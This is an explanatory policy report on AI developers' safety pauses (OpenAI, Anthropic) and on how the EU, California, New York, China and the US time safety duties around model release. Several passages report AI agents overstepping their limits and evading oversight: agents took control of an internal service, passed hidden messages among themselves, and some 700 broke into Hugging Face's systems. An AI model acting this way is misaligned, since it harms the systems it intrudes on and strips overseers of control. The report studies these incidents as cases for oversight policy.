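That August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and decided to monitor training runs in which its most capable models use tools. Both measures applied to training, where the trouble had started. The next case arose just before a release, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI lacked a dependable way to keep the model within the limits its users set. That is mostly a matter of training, so OpenAI could not simply add a classifier in the last week.

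Halting the release prevented customers' agents from causing this kind of trouble, but it didn't make the model safe for OpenAI to use. The company still has the weights, and it needs to isolate and monitor the model whenever staff run it.

One way to deal with this is to require a safety case before training as well as before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries already use these structured arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, and says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop. The standard that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would work similarly. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could find that a model had reached the proposed capability limit halfway through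 a run. The company would then have to make its case before continuing the run.

A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from forecasts and from the strength of its containment. It would have to show that the model can't reach outside systems even if it tries, that someone would notice an attempt, and that this person could stop the run. The developer could update the argument as training produced checkpoints to test.

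The restart on 7 July shows how requiring a written argument might help. After finding that agents had taken control of an internal service, OpenAI made specific repairs and resumed its evaluations the next day. If it had needed a written argument first, someone would have had to explain why the agents couldn't do the same thing through another flaw. Staff might have written a poor argument and carried on, especially with nobody outside the company to read it. But they would at least have had to collect the warnings from May and June in one document, where the leaders who didn't know about the message system could have seen them.

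### What Anthropic has paused

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited AI's potential benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He also announced four delays at Anthropic, which cover different stages.

| What Anthropic delayed | What may continue | How long |
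|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited use by staff | While it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model | Smaller-scale internal research | From November to January, or longer |
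| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models' capabilities | Security and alignment work, once the company has approved the model for internal use | 14 days after training |

Some news reports conflated the pause in pretraining with the pause in releases. Only the pretraining pause is set at six weeks, and the pause in releases has no fixed length. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic was holding back the releases because the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause concerns general release, so it doesn't clearly rule out giving a new model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

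Amodei said that no incident had caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft, the danger METR considered hardest to reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it also set up restricted computer systems for its most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with its own. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number means little unless we know how severe the issues were. The staff moves are better evidence that the company took the work seriously, because they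 take people away from building models.

The 14-day wait addresses a different risk, that a new model could pass a hidden fault on to its successor before anyone notices. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental and limited to models that advance the frontier.

Two weeks is short compared with the time OpenAI took to deal with its failures. The agents there began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, 14 days later. OpenAI needed almost eight more weeks to understand and contain the problem. The comparison is loose, because people looking for faults in a new model should find them faster than people who suspect nothing. But a 14-day wait would help only if Anthropic used it to examine the model thoroughly and was willing to extend it when something looked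 wrong.

The wait would also slow development only a little. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 12 weeks. Adding 14 days to each cycle would make it at most 17% longer, and less if researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would make each cycle at most 71% to 107% longer.

### Too weak, or harmful?

Critics who think Anthropic's steps are too weak mainly object that the company still judges its own safety. thezvi praises the promise to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but says companies have not fully kept it because they also want to protect trade secrets. He thinks audits and risk reports will achieve little unless someone can act on a bad result. He also points out that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the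 company would find out in time. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, since OpenAI's staff had several of the relevant facts and carried on.

Other critics had already given up on Anthropic. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. One of the speakers, Jacob Coxon, was a former employee who had resigned over safety. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan suggests that Amodei proposed a waiting period partly in response to such concerns.

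Even with the six-week delay, development may be faster than it was a year earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks out of 26 would still make as much progress in the other 20 as in 40 weeks of 2025. This rough calculation suggests that the delay gives safety staff some extra time but does not slow development to its 2025 pace.

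People who think these steps are harmful worry about what happens while a careful company waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article that should be read with some caution, collects the harshest reactions. One is that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint while asking for laws to slow its rivals. Another, from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is that such laws would protect large companies that can afford lawyers and give a lot of power to a regulator that nobody oversees.

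Le Pogam's objection applies to the proposed laws but has little bearing on voluntary delays. The suspicion about the schedule is harder to dismiss, because only Anthropic knows whether it could have started pretraining in November. Freedom Bunker also reports that the company's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October, with the stated aim of protecting the weights from theft. If so, the essay added little new about pretraining, but Anthropic had given much the same reason to investors, who could sue if it was false.

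The delays don't seem to have frightened those investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. One morning's trading can't show what the delays will cost, especially when rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company were also circulating. But the rise weakens the claim that a listed company's shares will immediately fall if it announces a safety delay.

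Other developers have followed only in part. OpenAI matched Anthropic's earlier promise on outside evaluators, and it had already paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra for its own reasons. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September but before he announced these delays. Johnson reports that Anthropic meant its pause to push other companies towards a larger halt. Johnson, Nolan and Lotz name no other company that had agreed to hold back its releases or pretraining in the same way, though all three wrote on the day of the announcement.

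## What does the law require to be in place on the day of release?

A company that launches a leading AI model in California has to publish a report on it by release day, but doesn't need anyone's approval. In the European Union, it also needs some working safeguards, including machine-readable marks on the content its system generates. China requires companies to file with a regulator before they open a chatbot to the public. The US government invites developers to submit their most capable models for testing, but doesn't require it.

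The table lists the main rules as they stood in December 2026, roughly in the order they apply to a launch. It leaves out Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI. EU fines are the higher of the two amounts given.

| When | Rule | Duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | EU AI Act, largest models | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce serious risks | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
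| Before public launch | China, generative AI measures | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| Before release to trusted partners | US, Executive Order 14409 | Optional government access for up to 30 days | National Security Agency and others | None |
| By release day | EU code of practice | Safety report to the AI Office | AI Office | None of its own |
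| By release day | California, SB 53 | Public transparency report | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| By release day, from 1 January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Public transparency report | State financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| From launch; older systems by 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks | AI Office or national authorities | 3% or €15 million |
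| From launch | China, labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Set by other laws |
| Since 2 August 2026 | California, SB 942 | Marks and a free detection tool | Attorney general, city and county lawyers | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Since 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Safeguards against intimate images and child abuse material | AI Office or national authorities | 7% or €35 million |
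| Within 15 days of discovery | California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |

### Duties that begin before release

The earliest duty under EU law can begin during training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notice can be due before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but the Commission doesn't have to approve it.

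The Act states these duties in general terms, and the code of practice supplies the detail. Signatories promise to send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. The report describes the model, its risks and its safeguards, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report straight away. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

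According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots. Companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, regulators expect them to do both before the public launch, so the filing works much like a licence. But the tests concentrate on content that Chinese law forbids, including political content, so passing them is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon.

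The American scheme comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

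The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get access, not from general release. If the partners then got the model nine weeks before the public, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, the government could have it about three months before general release. But the order sets no period for a developer that releases straight to the public.

Four months later, on 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the resulting scheme, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. He called it a "de facto" licensing system. Although the scheme is voluntary, developers have reason to hesitate before declining, because ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued the directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline.

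The government also has little capacity to test models itself. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. According to CIO Dive, its parent agency announced in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to tests before deployment, then took the announcement down.

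### Reports due on release day

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the clearest example of a duty tied to release day. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy it. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January.

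For a smaller developer, the report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information.

Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, which is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring safeguards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover catastrophic risk from a model's use inside the company too. These commitments used to be voluntary, but a company can now be fined for breaking them.

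However, the company still writes its own framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause would therefore have been lawful as long as it met that deadline. When a framework is vague, it is also hard to tell whether the company has broken it. That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. A judge would have to work out what OpenAI had meant before deciding whether it had complied.

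New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's.

Since January 2026, California has also required developers to post documentation of a generative AI system's training data before they make the system available to Californians, according to CalMatters' summary of the law. The documentation could help outsiders see whether a developer had filtered out dangerous material, but the law doesn't require any filtering.

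### Marks and detection tools

The AI Act's marking rules require a working safeguard as well as a document. Under Article 50(2), providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 have to comply from the start, and older ones had until 2 December. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) created this grace period to give existing providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". It also postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, because standards and supervisors weren't ready.

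The Act requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the limits of each kind of content. It sets no minimum detection rate. A text watermark that misses many short or edited passages might therefore comply if nobody has a clearly better method that the company could afford.

California's SB 942 requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that recognises images, video and audio made by those generators. They must also embed a hidden mark in this content and give users the option of a visible one. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. OpenAI extended its public checker to audio two days earlier, on 31 July. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, though the company may have had other reasons.

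SB 942 doesn't cover text, so OpenAI and Anthropic can let only selected organisations use their text detectors without breaking the law. A teacher in California has no legal right to use either detector to check an essay.

Since 1 September 2025, China has required both visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Its rules also require online platforms to check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one. A duty on developers alone would leave out this check, without which the hidden label doesn't help viewers.

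### The ban on intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Older systems get no extra time. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a system that is intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

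The European Union describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs and outputs. Providers must also correct misuse that they notice or that people report. The required minimum rises as competitors' safeguards improve. xAI would struggle to defend a launch like that of Grok's editing tool on X in December 2025, because competing products already had the limits that tool lacked.

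But the ban would have covered fewer of Grok's images than its origins suggest. It applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and expressly excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. Many of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and xAI could have allowed most of those without breaking the ban. The ban would cover the topless celebrity videos from Grok Imagine.

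Under the regulation, the second kind of breach applies only if the system produces the material "without requiring significant technical modification". This wording matters for open weights because a regulator could reasonably decide that leaving out a separate filter, as many users of Stable Diffusion did, isn't a significant modification. The developer would then need a safeguard inside the model, such as filtered training data, before publishing the weights. After publication, it only has to make corrections that are reasonable given how it distributed the model.

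According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, breaking the ban carries the Act's highest tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office can also charge a company it supervises up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it ignores an order. These payments would take 511 days to reach 7% of annual turnover, so the maximum fine is the larger threat for any shorter breach.

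### What companies must report afterwards

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

California defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers but injured nobody. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion only if the agents' behaviour fitted the fourth definition, and lawyers could argue either way. The law ought to cover such an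 intrusion clearly.

Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the California Legislature later made them confidential. The state may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model without its residents finding out.

The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also sets deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls, which should stop models from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly, address the year's break-ins more directly than any of the release-day reports do.

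The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model causes damage and the victim sues, a court might ask why the developer had no external auditor when its rivals did.

### Disclosure, safeguards and the power to stop a release

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. A large developer could report on release day that its model has a serious weakness and still comply, as long as the report is honest and its own framework allows the launch. The attorney general can seek a fine for a missing or misleading report, but SB 53 doesn't let anyone forbid the release.

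The EU's rules on systemic risk, marking and intimate images require developers to have safeguards, so a company can't comply just by admitting that it has none. Regulators will usually find out after launch whether the safeguards work, because the AI Office may not receive the developer's report until the day the model goes on sale.

After a model is released, the AI Act lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. This power is strong over hosted models but much weaker over open weights.

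China is the only one of these jurisdictions where a routine official step usually comes before a public launch. The United States has shown that a government can stop a model without a law written for that purpose, but the abrupt Fable 5 order is a poor example to copy. A law that set out the grounds for stopping a model, the evidence needed and a right of appeal would give developers more certainty and might be easier to defend in court.

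### Why legislators chose disclosure

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down, and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

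Newsom then convened a group of experts to draw up a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group recommended more transparency, partly because legislators lacked the evidence to write more specific rules. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored both bills, presented SB 53 as a way to strengthen public trust without holding back innovation. Observers quoted there thought Newsom was more likely to sign a bill that replaced engineering requirements with disclosure.

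Even so, legislators removed some of the checks on what companies disclose. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the auditing industry needed time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* confirms that the final law has no audit requirement. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

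The federal reason is simpler. Trump's June order says that his administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The case for requiring disclosure rather than approval is fairly strong when nobody knows what a good safeguard looks like. An approval system needs a standard and an agency able to apply it. An agency as small as the Commerce Department's testing centre would either delay every launch or approve whatever companies sent it. A statute that named particular safeguards in 2025 might also have required companies to keep using that year's expensive classifiers, which Anthropic replaced with far cheaper ones within months.

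But this argument doesn't apply equally to every danger. Developers already knew how to stop an image editor from undressing people in photographs, and the EU could reasonably require them to do it. The argument also assumes that somebody can use the reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers publish model and system cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An outsider reading such a card can't tell whether the company considered a danger and dismissed it or never thought of it.

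The report's timing is another weakness. A report published at launch can help customers decide whether to use a model, but outside researchers have no chance to object before the public is exposed to it. If the law required the report two weeks earlier, developers would lose some secrecy about their launch dates but little else.

### Late and missing safety documents

Before these laws applied, several large developers launched models without the safety documents that people expected.

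| Launch in 2025 | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Short model card, mid-April | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | No system card | |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July | Model card, 20 August | Six weeks |

Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report with every significant new public model. It explained the delay in publishing the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model's first version "experimental", but within days anyone could use that version in the free Gemini app. When Google published the model card, outside experts complained that it contained too little detail about the results of dangerous-capability tests.

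SB 53 would probably have made Google's delay illegal if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Google hasn't published how many it took. Google could have argued that an experimental release was exempt, because the law doesn't treat a model as deployed when outsiders get it mainly for development or evaluation. That argument would be hard to defend for a free app with millions of users.

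The same reasoning applies to Grok 4. Whether it applies to GPT-4.1 is less clear. OpenAI said the model needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. California now defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, but outsiders can't check that amount unless the developer discloses it.

European law might have changed less. Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary. The code allows a report to be up to 15 business days late, which would have given Google until 15 April 2025, almost exactly when its card appeared. Google would still have had to send an interim report at launch, so the AI Office would have known more than it did at the time, but users might not have.

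The threat of a fine probably would not have changed Google's timetable. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it took in California's maximum fine of $1 million roughly every minute and a half. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would come to about $10.5 billion. An official finding that a company had broken a safety law might worry its executives more than California's fine, and writing the report on time takes little extra work if the tests are already done. SB 53 is therefore likely to prevent late reports. It would do much less to prevent a company from releasing a model before testing is finished, because a large developer can publish a report on time that describes incomplete tests.

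## How could legal duties be timed to match the readiness of safeguards?

Legislators can start a duty on a fixed date or when something happens, such as a standard being published or a model reaching a certain level of ability. For a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, a promising option is a readiness trigger, which starts the duty once companies have the standards or tools they need to comply. The trigger needs a final date on which the duty starts even if those standards or tools aren't ready. The European Commission proposed such a rule in 2025, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the harm can't be undone, any duty that starts after release comes too late.

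### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could reverse cheaply if they proved wrong.

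In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic first supported laws that only required disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought future models might help someone make biological weapons, but it didn't know how the risk would appear or how best to test for it. It expected a detailed law to create pointless work and miss the main dangers, while disclosure would produce evidence for a stricter law later. By mid-2026 Amodei thought this evidence existed. His account is plausible, though disclosure was also the cheapest kind of regulation for his company.

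A government can pass a law without writing every technical detail into it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough safety rules early and keep revising them, as they do with software. He suggested that critics judge a company less on the rigor of its first version than on how often it revises the rules and whether it resolves the questions they left open. This works well for company policies, but statutes are much harder to revise, so legislators who want to follow his advice should let an agency set the technical details.

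The dilemma is also worse for some AI products than for others. Consumer groups had described months in advance what Grok's image editor would do, so nobody needed more knowledge to foresee it. Governments keep much of their leverage over a hosted model after release, but with open weights they lose most of it on release day, before they have had time to learn anything from public use.

### Seven ways to set the clock

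Suppose, using invented dates, that a company finishes an image generator in month 0, and people can use it to fake photographs of strangers. A standard for preventing this comes out in month 9, and the first tool that meets it is ready in month 12. The company releases the generator as soon as the law allows and adds the tool only when the law requires it.

| Clock | Rule in this example | When strangers are unprotected | How long customers wait | Who gains by stalling |
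|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The duty starts in month 15 | Months 0–15 | No wait | Companies that can get legislators to move the date |
| Grace period | The duty starts in month 15, or month 21 for products already on sale | Months 0–21 | No wait | Companies already on the market |
| Readiness trigger with a final deadline | The duty starts 6 months after the standard, and by month 24 at the latest | Months 0–15 | No wait | Anyone who can slow the standard down, by up to 9 months |
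| Capability threshold | A generator that fools most viewers needs the tool before release | Never if it is over the threshold; indefinitely if it is under | 12 months if it is over | A developer whose tests understate what its model can do |
| Approval before release | A regulator takes 3 months to check the tool | Never, if the check is sound | 15 months | Rivals already on sale, and officials afraid of blame |
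| Waiting period | The company waits 3 months before release | From month 3, indefinitely | 3 months | A company that does nothing useful during the wait |
| Repair after a warning | After a warning in month 2, the company has 1 month to fix the product or switch it off | Months 0–3 | No wait at first, then none can use it in months 3–12 | A company that can keep disputing the warning |

A fixed date is simple, and everyone can plan for it, but legislators have to guess when the tool will be ready. In this example they chose a date three months after it was ready. If they had chosen month 6, no company could have complied for half a year, and each would have had to withdraw its product, break the law or lobby for a delay.

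A grace period spares companies from making expensive changes to existing products at short notice. It can allow more harm than its length suggests, because use of a successful product keeps growing. If use of an image generator doubles every six months and the harmful share of its pictures stays the same, people make about a fifth more harmful pictures during a six-month grace period than in the previous 15 months combined. A grace period also gives companies a reason to launch just before the cut-off, so that their products qualify.

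The readiness trigger avoids the guess, but its timing depends on what counts as ready. In the example, a duty that started one month after the standard would take effect two months before any tool worked. Legislators could instead start the duty once a tool works, but the companies best able to build one would then have a reason not to, because the duty would not apply until someone did. A final deadline would limit how much they could gain by delaying.

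Capability thresholds and approval rules both delay a product's release until the safeguard is ready, so they suit harm that is severe and hard to reverse. An approval rule covers every product in its scope, so customers wait longer even for harmless ones. A threshold avoids delaying harmless products, but someone has to measure the capability correctly. A waiting period is easy to enforce because it needs no such measurement. It gives people time to build or test a safeguard but doesn't by itself require them to do so.

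A duty to repair is useful for harm that nobody predicted, because legislators don't have to describe the safeguard in advance. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 imposes such a duty by requiring online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from a person shown in it without consent. However, a duty to repair never protects the first victims, and it does little about copies the company doesn't control. Legislators also have to specify what happens when no repair exists yet. If the company in the example could leave its generator running while it waited for the tool, strangers would go unprotected for 12 months instead of three.

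### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The AI Act sets many duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that sort job applicants and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must, for example, manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI inside regulated products a year later.

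In November 2025 the Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, listed delays in much of what companies needed: technical standards, guidance, and the appointment of national authorities and the bodies that check products. Companies would have had to guess how to comply, then perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared.

The Commission therefore proposed to decide itself when the compliance periods would begin. Once it had confirmed that adequate support existed, stand-alone uses would have six months to comply and regulated products would have 12. If it never confirmed this, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stresses that the Commission's decision, not the publication of a standard, would have started the compliance periods. The Commission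 could also have based its decision on official guidelines instead of a standard.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament research briefing, reports that the small-business association SME United wanted the duties delayed until both standards and official guidance were available. Two telecoms groups wanted the delay to last until a full year after the standards were in place. The technology association CCIA Europe supported a delay but preferred fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay because people would go longer without the Act's protections.

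Lawyers and analysts mostly objected to the uncertainty. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses would face a "moving target", because the Commission could start the countdown to compliance early. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) similarly argued that a package meant to simplify the law could complicate it.

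The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both rejected the trigger, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law of July 2026 made the Commission's two final dates the only ones, as CCIA Europe had asked.

This delayed compliance by at most about ten months for stand-alone uses and about a year for regulated products. If the Commission had confirmed that everything was ready on 27 July 2026, the day the law took effect, stand-alone uses would have had to comply from late January 2027. The real difference was probably smaller, because the duties were postponed precisely because the standards were missing.

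Still, the trigger was the better design for the people the Act protects. It had the same final dates, so it could only have brought the duties forward. The complaint about an uncertain start date is fair but not very strong, since every company would have had at least six months' notice. A more serious worry is that the Commission might never have used its power, because any decision to start the notice period would have met heavy lobbying and doing nothing would have been easier.

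The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It didn't do a full impact assessment of what people might lose in the meantime, saying there were no policy options to compare meaningfully. But fixed dates were one such option, and legislators chose them less than eight months after the Commission published its proposal.

The law's late publication created another problem. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the law was published on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower competitors could now put off spending. If companies conclude that the EU will move a deadline when enough of them are late, they will take the 2027 and 2028 deadlines less seriously.

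Legislators were stricter about marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period for generators already on the market, and CCIA Europe wanted six months more. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms that the final law allowed four months, until 2 December 2026. There was less reason to wait because the marking tools were more developed and several large companies had marked images for years.

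### A deadline set before the technology existed

A law can also be designed to make companies invent a missing tool, which none of the EU's options was. The US Congress tried this in 1970, when it amended the Clean Air Act. New cars of model year 1975 had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, and 1976 models also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models. Carmakers had nothing ready for mass production that could meet these limits. The law set fines of up to $10,000 per car, but allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency to grant a single one-year extension if the companies had tried in good faith and the technology still wasn't available.

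The carmakers asked for the extra year in 1972, and the agency refused. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back. It reasoned that wrongly refusing an extension could do enormous damage to the industry and its workers, while wrongly granting one would mean a year of somewhat dirtier air. The agency then granted the extension but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars had a catalytic converter, which turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases.

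Further postponements followed, and Congress itself rewrote the timetable in 1974 and 1977.

| Pollutant | Original model year for the 90% cut | Model year the limit took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 | 5 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981 | 6 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | From 1994, after a weaker limit in 1981 | At least 18 years |

The law failed as a timetable, but it worked quite well at getting the technology built. Most new American cars had converters within five years. The deadline also gave smaller companies a chance to embarrass larger ones. While Detroit's carmakers were saying they couldn't meet the 1975 limits, Honda showed that one of its engines could meet them without a converter.

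The interim limits are probably the most useful part for AI, because a regulator that grants more time can require the best available protection in the meantime. If a text watermark isn't reliable enough yet, the regulator could still require the developer to keep records that let a court check whether its model produced a passage. The regulator can also ask for proof of effort before agreeing to a delay, which the EU did not do for its general postponement.

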